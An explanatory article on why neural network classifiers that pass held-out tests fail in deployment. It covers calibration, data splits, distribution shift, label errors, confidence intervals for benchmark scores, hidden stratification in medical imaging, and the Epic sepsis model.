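# Why neural networks that pass their tests fail in use, and what uncertainty estimates can do about it

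## What a held-out test measures

A neural network classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, a scanned page or an X-ray, to one of a fixed list of classes. Engineers set up a structure with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training procedure gradually changes the weights until the outputs match the labels on a large collection of examples. The engineers then score the classifier on a held-out test set, a group of labelled examples that they kept out of training. That score is usually the main evidence that a model works when someone publishes it, buys it or moves it into deployment, meaning use on real cases outside the test.

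A model can score well on a held-out test and still fail in deployment. It may miss one kind of patient, lose accuracy at a new hospital, or give wrong answers with 99% confidence. The score may not reveal these failures because it is an average that depends on which cases are in the test.

### From class scores to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, and the class with the highest number becomes the answer. To turn these class scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities, most classifiers apply the softmax formula, in use since at least 1989:

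$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%. Engineers call the largest of these probabilities "confidence" because they treat it as the chance that the answer is right.

The formula does not guarantee that confidence matches accuracy. Doubling the three scores to 4, 2 and 0 raises the confidence from 67% to 87%, but the order of the classes stays the same, so the answer and the accuracy on any test do not change. Training tends to raise confidence in the same way. It usually minimises a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that once a network classifies almost every training example correctly, training can still reduce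 the penalty by raising confidence further. Agreement between confidence and accuracy, called calibration, therefore has to be checked separately.

A network's confidence can also change when the content of the input stays the same. In an example from *Confidence estimation in Deep Neural networks via density modelling* (2017), confidence was 0.92 for the original photograph, 0.88 when all its pixel values were multiplied by 0.7, and 0.97 when they were multiplied by 1.3.

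A softmax layer also has no built-in way to lower its confidence on inputs unlike the training data. A network trained only on digits can learn to give lower confidence to a scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7, but it hasn't been trained to do the same for a picture of a shirt. Even so, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, found that confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than the theory suggests. When they compared a random image from a familiar source with one from an unfamiliar source, the network was less confident about the unfamiliar one 75% to 99% of the time, depending on the network and the images. They attribute this to the way a deep network filters its input for the features that separate its training classes. An unfamiliar image contains few of those features, or contains them in odd combinations, so the class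 scores are closer together and softmax spreads the probability more evenly.

### Training, validation and test data

Engineers normally divide their labelled data into three parts. They fit the weights on the training set. They use the validation set to compare versions of the model, choose settings such as the size of the network, and decide when to stop training. They then score the finished model on the test set. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) gives two thirds for training and one third for testing as a typical division, or 90/10 when data are plentiful, and advises using the test set only once. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes the split as the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on, in which researchers can do anything they like with the training set and then rank the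 resulting models on the test set.

What a test score measures depends on how the data were split. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) traces what may be the first split to Woody Bledsoe, who around 1960 had a set of letters and digits from 50 writers. Bledsoe trained on 40 writers and tested on the other 10, so the score (about 60% errors) measured how well the method read the handwriting of new writers. In the raw material for MNIST, a famous set of handwritten digits, the training digits came from US Census Bureau employees and the test digits from high school students. The makers of MNIST shuffled the two groups together before splitting, so a test on MNIST measures how well a model reads more digits from the same mix of employees and students. It doesn't measure how well a model trained only on the employees' digits would read the students' digits.

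### The guarantee and its conditions

Random splitting buys a real guarantee. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe it as a contract about a model's aggregate performance on future data from the training source. Nickel (2024), in *No Free Delivery Service*, gives the mathematics. Suppose the $m$ test cases are independent random draws from the same source as the future cases. Then for any small probability $\delta$,

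$$\Pr\left(\left|\text{test error} - \text{true error}\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}\right) \ge 1 - \delta$$

where the true error is the average over the whole source. With 1,000 test cases and $\delta = 0.05$, the two errors lie within 4.3 percentage points of each other in at least 95 out of 100 such tests. The bound holds for any model, whatever its design and whatever data went into training it. An engineer needs no theory of how the network works, only confidence in how the test cases arrived. That is the great strength of the method, and it puts the whole burden on a few conditions about the data.

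The condition that fails most visibly is that future cases come from the same source. RVL-CDIP is the standard benchmark for sorting document pages into 16 types. Its 400,000 pages come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, and all date from before 2006 and nearly all are scans of paper. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) took models trained on this benchmark and tested them on 1,002 documents of the same types from other sources, most of them newer. Models that use only the page image lost 16 to 28 points of accuracy, while models that use the text lost 3 to 4. The image models' confidence also became worse at distinguishing documents of the 16 types from other documents, falling toward chance.

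Often nobody drew a sample from the relevant source. For example, people rate films that a streaming service has already offered them, but the service wants to predict what they would think of all the others. Nickel proves that when data pile up on a few popular people and items, no estimate from a test set is reliable for the vast majority of the system, even after reweighting the cases and under favorable assumptions about the regularity of people's tastes. The proof treats every pairing of person and film as equally important. The result is less relevant to a company that cares only about the pairings its own service produces, because that problem is easier.

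Test cases must also be new. In RVL-CDIP, 35.2% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages, where near-duplicates include two copies of one form with different entries. Among product specifications, 82% do. The test score therefore reflects memorization as well as skill. Larson and Leach found almost the same rate in the validation set, so the duplicates are spread throughout the collection and a new random split would not remove them.

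Test labels can also be wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten popular test sets. Larson and Leach reviewed all 400,000 pages of RVL-CDIP and put its label error rate at about 10.5%, ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. The best published accuracy on that benchmark is 98.8%, which a model can reach only by agreeing with the wrong label on roughly nine pages in every hundred.

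Bad answer keys can also hide a model's ability. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review questions that GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, had apparently got wrong every time. On three benchmarks built from public exercises and exams, or from problems of similar difficulty, the reviewers blamed the question, the answer key or the grading program in 148 of 152 cases. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the key had the equivalent $\sqrt{6}P/18$. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the review. Part of that rise comes from dropping flawed questions, which left only 116 of the 202, but the original score was still a poor measure of the model.

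Duplicates can inflate a model's test score, while wrong labels can lower it by counting correct answers as errors. When Larson and Leach corrected the labels, removed the duplicated test pages and erased the lawsuit codes stamped on the paper, which often reveal the document type, the 13 models they retrained scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher than before.

An average also gives every case equal weight, which users seldom do. A missed cancer lowers the score as much as a missed cold, and a type of case that makes up 1% of the test can lower the score by at most one percentage point.

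Finally, nobody may use the test set to choose the model. If engineers fix $k$ models in advance and score them all on $n$ cases, the largest error in the scores grows only like $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. If they look at each score before designing the next model, the error can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$, according to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019). For 1,000 models and 10,000 cases, ignoring constants, these errors are about 3 and 32 percentage points. For example, engineers could generate many models that guess yes or no at random, keep those that beat 50% on the test, and let them vote. The vote would score well above 50% on that test but do no better than chance on new cases.

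In practice, researchers have reused popular test sets for years with less damage than this. When others built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedure, every model scored lower, but models that had done better on the old test generally did better on the new one too. If researchers had mainly been fitting their models to the old test, the newest models should have lost the most, but on CIFAR-10 they lost the least. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* attributes the general drop to the new data differing slightly from the old, even though the procedure was carefully copied.

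### Four measures on one table

"Average performance" can mean several things. Suppose a model screens 1,000 people for a disease that 50 of them have, and flags everyone whose score is high.

| Model's score | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (flagged) | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Middle | 8 | 190 | 198 |
| Low | 2 | 700 | 702 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model gets right. Here the model correctly flags 40 sick people and correctly leaves 890 healthy people alone, so it is right for 930 of 1,000 people, or 93%. A program that flags nobody would reach 95%. The same effect appears in real data. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* describes a simple model that predicts from 1994 census records whether an American earned more than $50,000. It is right for about 85% of people overall and nearly 93% of women, largely because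 almost no women in the data earned that much, so guessing "no" is nearly always right.

Sensitivity is the share of actual positives that the model flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are actually positive, here 40 of 100, or 40%. Flagging more cases to raise sensitivity tends to lower positive predictive value. If the clinic also flags the middle band, sensitivity rises to 96% (48 of 50) and positive predictive value drops to 16% (48 of 298).

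AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. It does not depend on the threshold the clinic chooses. The table contains 50 × 950 = 47,500 positive-negative pairs, and the positive case scores higher in 43,860 of them, counting ties as half, for an AUROC of 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

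Each measure averages over different cases, so each responds differently when the cases change. If this model were used in a clinic where half the patients are ill, and it scored sick and healthy people as before, its sensitivity and AUROC would not change, but its positive predictive value would rise from 40% to about 93%. None of the four measures depends on which ten patients the model missed, so you can't tell from them whether those patients have nothing in common or all have the same rare form of the disease.

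### Brittleness

Engineers call a component brittle when it works well within some bounds and poorly outside them. Critics often call neural networks brittle. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, argues that a network won't necessarily work well within its bounds or poorly outside them.

The best image classifiers of 2020 misclassified more than one in 100 test images from the same source as their training data. IEC 61508, a common industrial safety standard, has four levels for equipment that operates only occasionally, with maximum failure rates from one in 10 uses to one in 10,000. A failure rate above one in 100 qualifies only for the lowest level. Requirements for continuous use are much stricter. A system that processes ten images a second would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to stay within one failure per thousand hours, the least strict limit in the aviation standards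 that Lohn compares. Lohn acknowledges that a single network need not meet the target alone, because designers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts if the parts fail independently. Models have improved since 2020, but the gap was several orders of magnitude, and label errors limit how far a test could confirm that it had closed, since a test set with 3% wrong labels cannot be used to certify a failure rate of one in a thousand.

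To test for collapse outside the bounds, Lohn damaged 1,000 ImageNet photographs in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and patches that covered part of the picture, each at ten strengths. The accuracy of five standard networks mostly declined gradually, though more suddenly for some kinds of damage than for others. Published results for Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser, were similar. It got 3.1% of words wrong on one set of clearly read sentences, against 5.0% for human listeners, and 21.6% wrong on real noisy recordings, against 11.8% for humans. Its accuracy fell more than the humans' did, but it did not collapse.

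This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the first half. Lohn did not test people on the damaged photographs, and some of the accents and noise in the speech tests may have been present in the training data. Blurring a photograph also leaves its subject and setting unchanged, whereas Larson and Leach's image models lost up to 28 points on documents that differed in age, origin and medium at once.

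If accuracy does decline gradually, there is no clear point at which to stop trusting a model. Lohn concludes that certifying a model requires estimating how often real inputs will differ from the training data, how much they will differ, and how accurate the model is at each degree of difference. An ordinary held-out test can't provide these estimates, because all its cases come from the same distribution as the training data.

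## How uncertain a test score is

Even when the test cases and the future cases come from the same source, a test score is only an estimate, because a different random sample of cases would have given a slightly different score. The standard error measures how much the score typically varies from one sample to another. For an accuracy $\hat{p}$ on $n$ independent cases it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

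A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the test score. A classifier that gets 950 of 1,000 cases right has a measured accuracy of 95% and a standard error of 0.69 percentage points, so its interval is 95% plus or minus about 1.4 points. The 95% confidence level means that if engineers repeated the test many times with new samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many cases.

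The bound in the previous section was wider, at 4.3 points for a test of this size, because it has to hold for any true accuracy and any number of cases. The standard error uses the observed accuracy, and scores near 95% vary less than scores near 50%. It also relies on the approximation that averages of many cases follow a bell curve, which fails in small tests. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that intervals based on this approximation and meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. When a model gets every question right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, even though 20 correct answers out of 20 don't prove that the model never errs. Bowyer and colleagues recommend, among other methods, an interval that Edwin Wilson published in 1927, which runs from 84% to 100%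 for 20 out of 20.

### Related questions

The formula treats every case as new evidence. Ten questions about one passage of text provide less evidence than ten questions about ten passages, because a model that misreads the passage may get several of them wrong. Similarly, several X-rays of one patient provide less evidence than the same number from different patients. Bledsoe's test sampled the handwriting of only ten people, however many characters each of them wrote.

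If cases come in groups of $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two cases in the same group, the standard error grows by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

The grouping makes no difference when $\rho = 0$, and each group counts as a single case when $\rho = 1$. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculated the effect for language models, which are neural networks that generate text. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The ordinary standard error was 0.44 points, but the standard error that allowed for the grouping was 1.34 points. About 1,000 unrelated questions would have given the same uncertainty. On another reading test, with three or four questions per passage, the two standard errors differed by 10%.

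Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect by drawing many small tests from a small language model's answers to GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with many variants of each template. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each test had one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points when it had ten variants from each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both designs, and in the second they contained the model's score on the whole set only 51% of the time.

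The more alike the test cases in a group are, the more grouping adds to the uncertainty of a score. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, and tasks from one project have much less in common than variants of one template. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects, instead of at random from all 12, raised the standard deviation of the score from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

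Corrections like Miller's need a fair number of groups. If all 40 tasks come from one project, the results don't show how much projects differ, and the intervals Qiu calculated by resampling whole projects never contained the true score. Qiu instead estimates $\rho$ from the published results of earlier systems and widens the interval accordingly. On SWE-bench Verified, this brought the share of intervals containing the true score back to 94% or 95%.

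When one grader marks all the answers, the marks can also share the same errors. Many tests use a language model as the grader, and its marks depend on which model the testers chose and how they worded its instructions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that in two applications the ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that included this variation. Adding more questions made the ordinary confidence intervals less reliable, because they narrowed while the grader's errors stayed the same size.

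### Comparing two models

Suppose a second classifier gets 940 of the same 1,000 cases right. If the engineers treat the two scores as separate tests, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$. The gap is then 1.0 point, plus or minus 2.0, so it could easily be due to chance.

That calculation ignores that both classifiers were tested on the same cases. A case that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other, and cases that both get right or both get wrong don't help show which is better. Miller therefore recommends comparing models question by question. The standard error of the difference is then roughly the square root of the number of disagreements, divided by $n$. If only the first classifier is right on 15 cases and only the second on 5, the gap is 1.0 point plus or minus 0.9, so chance is unlikely to explain it. If they disagree on 100 cases, split 55 to 45,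 the gap is still 1.0 point but the interval is back to plus or minus 2.0.

Language models add another kind of noise, because most choose their words partly at random and may answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. Comparing two models by their overall scores can establish a difference only if it is at least 11 points. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang found that on most tests, for pairs of models with similar scores, randomness in the answers contributed more noise than the choice of questions did.

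### When a test finds no failures

If a model fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent cases, the chance of seeing no failure at all is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that brings this chance down to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is minus the natural logarithm of 0.05, rounded up from 2.996. Doctors use the same bound for the rate of a side effect that did not appear in a trial. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact form, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends $3/n$ for trials with more than 30 patients.

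*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the number of trials without a failure needed to show that the failure rate is below a given level: 29 for 10%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean tests. If one test fails, the bound after $n$ tests rises to about $4.7/n$, so the engineers would need about 474,000 tests in total, with no second failure, to show the same rate. The strictest level that Lohn quotes for equipment in occasional use, one failure in 10,000, would take 30,000 clean tests.

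These numbers apply only if the trials are independent and come from real operation. They also bound only the average failure rate. A model can meet the limit of 1 in 100,000 and still fail in 1 of every 100 cases of a particular type, if that type makes up 1 in 1,000 of the cases it handles.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to safety tests, in which testers try to get harmful output from a language model. Kaur asks how far a clean result should shift belief between two possible failure rates. If a model gives no harmful output on any of the 520 harmful requests in the AdvBench test set, the odds that its failure rate is 0.5% rather than 1% rise by a factor of about 14. The odds that the rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% rise by a factor of only 1.3.

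Skilled attacks can provide evidence with far fewer tests. Kaur supposes an attack that works 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed attack is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts are in the comparison of a 0.1% failure rate with a 0.05% one. But attackers do not sample from ordinary use, so the result is evidence about whether the model has the weakness and doesn't measure how often users will run into it.

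### Which questions the score is about

The same test results can give two different intervals, both correct, when one is for a model's accuracy on the fixed set of questions in the test and the other is for its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the first quantity benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the report in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3.

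Uncertainty about benchmark accuracy comes only from randomness in the model's answers, so testers can make it as small as they like by rerunning the benchmark. Uncertainty about generalized accuracy also comes from the choice of questions, and reruns don't reduce that part. In Wang's example, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, each giving the same answers on every run. One gets 50 right and the other 52. The second model is certainly better on those 100 questions. But each score would typically move by about 5 with a new set of questions, so a lead of 2 is weak evidence that the second model is better in general.

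Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (questions in physics, chemistry and biology), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The ordinary formula gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy, but its intervals are too wide for benchmark accuracy because they include a source of error that a fixed set of questions doesn't have.

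The report also tries generalized linear mixed models, a statistical method common in other fields. Here the method estimates an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question. On GPQA-Diamond, it produced accuracies similar to those from simple averaging, with narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. However, mixed models make more assumptions about the benchmark data than averaging does. NIST claims the advantage only for mixed models that are "well specified", meaning that the assumptions fit the data. The method includes some ways to check these assumptions.

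Mixed models can also show testers where the noise comes from. A group of the language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading small tables and one about judging whether arguments are logically valid. Results varied more from question to question on the table task, and more between attempts at the same question on the logic task. More attempts per question would therefore help more with the logic score, while testers would need more questions to make the table score more precise.

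Wang argues that generalized accuracy is the right target for most tests, because people rarely care about the particular questions on the test. Exceptions include a driving test with a published list of questions, and a famous open problem in mathematics, where one correct answer is enough.

### How often researchers report uncertainty

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers on language-model benchmarks and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The papers were drawn from 46,114 published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read the 522 and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially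 changed an old one.

Other findings affect what an interval would have meant. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks included any questions drawn at random from a defined set, and 12.3% used only data that was easy to get. The standard error assumes random draws from a population, which is hard to identify for most of these benchmarks. About four in ten reused questions from earlier benchmarks, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Almost half of the papers that defined the ability being tested used a contested definition, and only 53.4% of all the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability.

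The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read each paper in a sample of 46, and their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference.

Intervals matter most when the leading models have almost the same score, which is now common. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had high or very high saturation, meaning that they no longer separate the best models well.

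### Errors that more data will not reduce

A confidence interval accounts only for chance in which test questions were sampled. Leaked questions, wrong labels and repeated use of one test set bias the score, and a larger test with the same problems narrows the interval without correcting the bias.

Leaks are a particular problem for language models, because developers train them on huge amounts of public text that may include the benchmark and its answers. Suppose a model would get 80% of new questions right, but has memorized a fifth of a 1,000-question test. It scores 84%, with an interval from about 82% to 86%, which excludes the 80% it would get on new questions. With 10,000 questions and the same share of leaks, the interval narrows to 83.3% to 84.7%. Bean and colleagues note that models scored significantly lower on new questions resembling those in GSM8K, the set of school problems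 that GSM-Symbolic is based on, than on the originals, and that leaks are the likely reason. They advise benchmark makers to test for leaks and to keep some questions secret.

Wrong labels, by contrast, usually lower the score. The previous section gave an average of 3.3% wrong labels for ten popular test sets. At that rate, a model that is right 95% of the time will score about 92%. Comparing models question by question removes this error only if the wrong labels lower both models' scores equally. A model that has learned the labellers' habits, as the best ones on RVL-CDIP must have done, can outscore a model that is right more often. NIST suggests using the difficulty estimates from mixed models to find questions that may be faulty.

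Reusing a test set to compare models inflates the highest score. If 20 models are all exactly 95% accurate and make unrelated mistakes, the best of them will score about 96.3% on average on a test of 1,000 cases, just by luck. The inflation is smaller if the models make similar mistakes. An ordinary interval around the highest score is misleading because the formula assumes that the engineers picked the model before they saw the results. Bean and colleagues warn that years of work on one popular benchmark can produce methods that suit that benchmark in particular, even if nobody trains on its questions.

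One response is to keep the test data secret. In July 2026 NIST (2026) published the road map for its AI Technology Evaluation, in which organizations contribute unpublished data and NIST runs models that developers submit. The programme started with three tests, on quantum devices, genomics and events in videos, and results from one model. NIST hopes to expand to hundreds of tests and plans to publish every score with a measure of its uncertainty. Keeping test data secret helps keep them out of training data, but it does not correct wrong labels, and a developer who submits many versions can still learn from the published scores which changes helped.

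Keeping test data secret also doesn't make a result carry over to other data. NIST's *FAQs* caution users not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks. A confidence interval accounts for variation between samples from one source, but not for a change of source. A score of 90% on all 400,000 pages of RVL-CDIP would have an interval of plus or minus 0.1 points, yet Larson and Leach's image models lost 16 to 28 points on documents from elsewhere.

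## How a large test set hides failure on the cases that matter

A confidence interval shows how precise an average is, but even a precise average can hide a serious failure. Most classes contain several recognisable groups of cases, called subclasses. The label "lung cancer", for example, covers both solid tumours and fainter, partly solid ones. A subclass is hidden when the test set does not label it. If a hidden subclass is small, a model can misclassify much of it and still have a high overall score.

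### Accuracy as a weighted average

Suppose subclass $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the test cases, and a model gets a fraction $a_g$ of them right. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_g w_g\, a_g$$

so each subclass counts in proportion to its size. Take two models that read the same 10,000 scans, of which 9,800 are routine and 200 are urgent.

| Correct answers | Routine (9,800) | Urgent (200) | All (10,000) |
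|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9,702 (99%) | 120 (60%) | 9,822 (98.2%) |
| Model B | 9,604 (98%) | 190 (95%) | 9,794 (97.9%) |

Model A has the higher score, although it gets 80 urgent scans wrong and model B gets only 10 wrong. A is right on 98 more routine scans than B and 70 fewer urgent ones, so it gets 28 more scans right overall. An engineer who sees only the last column will choose A.

A's overall accuracy of 98.2% puts almost no limit on how badly it does on urgent scans. It makes 178 errors in all, so its accuracy on urgent scans could be anywhere from 11%, if every error fell on one, to 100%, if none did. The ranking also depends on the share of scans that are urgent, with A ahead only when that share is below one in 36. At a hospital where one scan in ten is urgent, B would score 97.7% and A 95.1%.

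A larger test measures performance on urgent scans more precisely only if it adds urgent scans and somebody marks which ones they are. Model A's overall score has a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.3 points, but its score on the 200 urgent scans has one of about 7 points. Adding 90,000 routine scans would shrink the first interval to less than 0.1 points and raise the overall score to 98.9%, but leave the second interval unchanged. Adding 90,000 scans in the original mix would bring in 1,800 more urgent ones, enough to narrow their interval to about 2 points if they are marked. If they aren't, the larger test would only make the engineers surer of the wrong choice, because A's lead would grow from 28 in 10,000 scans, which is about as large as chance could produce, to 280 in 100,000, which is far too large for chance.

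*Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (Homeyer, Geißler et al., 2022) therefore advises calculating a sample size for each relevant group of cases, as well as for the whole test. It also advises recording details such as the patient's age and the make of scanner, so that testers can identify each group and score it separately. Any measure that averages over cases also gives small groups little weight, including the calibration scores and coverage guarantees that later sections explain.

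### AUROC as an average over pairs

AUROC does not depend on how common a disease is, but it does depend on the mix of cases among the positives and among the negatives. If $p_i$ is the share of positives in group $i$, $q_j$ is the share of negatives in group $j$, and $A_{ij}$ is the chance that a positive from $i$ scores above a negative from $j$, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_i \sum_j p_i\, q_j\, A_{ij}$$

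Suppose 90% of the negatives are easy, such as healthy people, and the model ranks a positive above them 99% of the time. The other 10% are hard, such as people with a different illness that looks similar, and the model ranks a positive above them only 65% of the time. The overall AUROC is $0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.65 = 0.956$. Doctors rarely need help telling the sick from the plainly healthy, so the 0.65 may be the figure they care about. If the testers add healthy people until 99% of the negatives are easy, the AUROC rises to 0.987 even though the model is no better than before.

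AUROC can mislead because the overall AUROC can be higher than the AUROC within every group. Many of the pairs it compares have a positive from one group and a negative from another, and those comparisons may be easy. This can't happen with accuracy, since overall accuracy always lies between the accuracies of the best and worst groups.

### Chest drains and hip fractures

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known demonstration of these effects in real neural networks, using three sets of X-rays, in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They call the problem hidden stratification.

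One set, CXR14, has 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 conditions, including pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. A radiologist reviewing the mistakes of a publicly available network noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether a drain was present.

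The network's AUROC for collapsed lung was 0.87 overall, which matched earlier published results, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Positive predictive value was 90% with a drain and 60% without. A drain was present in 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set, so doctors had already found and treated most of the cases behind the score. Collapsed lungs can kill if untreated but are usually harmless once treated. A hospital that bought the network to catch them early would have been relying on it for the cases where it performed worst. The exact AUROCs need some caution, because an 80/20 average of 0.94 and 0.77 is 0.91, not 0.87, so the three figures can't all come from the same set of comparisons. The gap between the two groups is still large.

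The hip-fracture network had an AUROC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of the 643 fractures in its test set. A radiologist sorted the fractures by location and appearance. The network found 99.7% of the most common type, 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures (breaks across the neck of the thigh bone), and 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Subtle fractures were 6% of the total but about a third of the misses. Because there were only 38, the Wilson interval for their detection rate is wide, from about 76% to 96%, but it still excludes the overall rate of 98.1%.

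Oakden-Rayner and colleagues propose four reasons a network may perform poorly on a subclass. The subclass may be rare, its labels may be less accurate, its visual signs may be subtle, or the network may rely on a feature that often accompanies the label but is not part of the disease. The chest drain is one such feature. A later section explains why networks come to rely on them.

The third set of X-rays, MURA, shows arms and hands labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". The network's AUROC was 0.91 overall but 0.76 for worn joints, and inaccurate labels were the likely cause. Worn joints were common (43% of the abnormal cases), but the original labels had marked only 60% of them as abnormal, probably because radiologists often leave minor findings out of their reports.

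Rarity alone does not make a network perform poorly on a subclass. Metal implants made up 11% of MURA's abnormal cases, yet the network did better on them than on the rest, with an AUROC of 0.98. Sensitivity for the 29 subtrochanteric hip fractures, which were rarer than the subtle ones, was 95.7%, not significantly below the overall figure. The results from the three datasets are consistent with the four listed causes, but the causes are mixed together, so the results don't show how much each contributes.

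Later studies have found the same pattern. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that networks classifying small regions of mammograms were more likely to miss architectural distortion, in which breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, even after the analysis adjusted for breast density, race and age. Dense tissue affected false alarms but had no significant association with misses, so a network can perform poorly on a group for one kind of error and normally for the other. In cancer pathology, the review *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* still lists hidden stratification among the recurring failures of current systems and recommends that developers report sensitivity, with confidence intervals, for each subgroup.

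### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, sells hospitals a model that scores every patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour. Version 1, from 2018, is a regression, which adds up weighted facts about the patient. Version 2, from 2022, combines many decision trees. Neither is a neural network, but averages can hide failures in any kind of model, and few medical models have had so many independent tests. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for version 1. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies and got 0.65.

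The scores that matter most for this model are those from before doctors have recognised the illness, when a warning is most useful. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested version 1 on 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan, using the highest score from each stay. The AUROC was 0.87 with every score up to discharge, but 0.62 with only the scores from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had already ordered tests or treatment by then. With only the scores from before the first such order, the AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, and the model flagged one sepsis case in five.

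Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input, so part of its apparent skill came from the doctors' own suspicions. Hospitals also know less about a patient early in a stay, which explains another part of the drop. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that did not use doctors' orders, and its score also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51.

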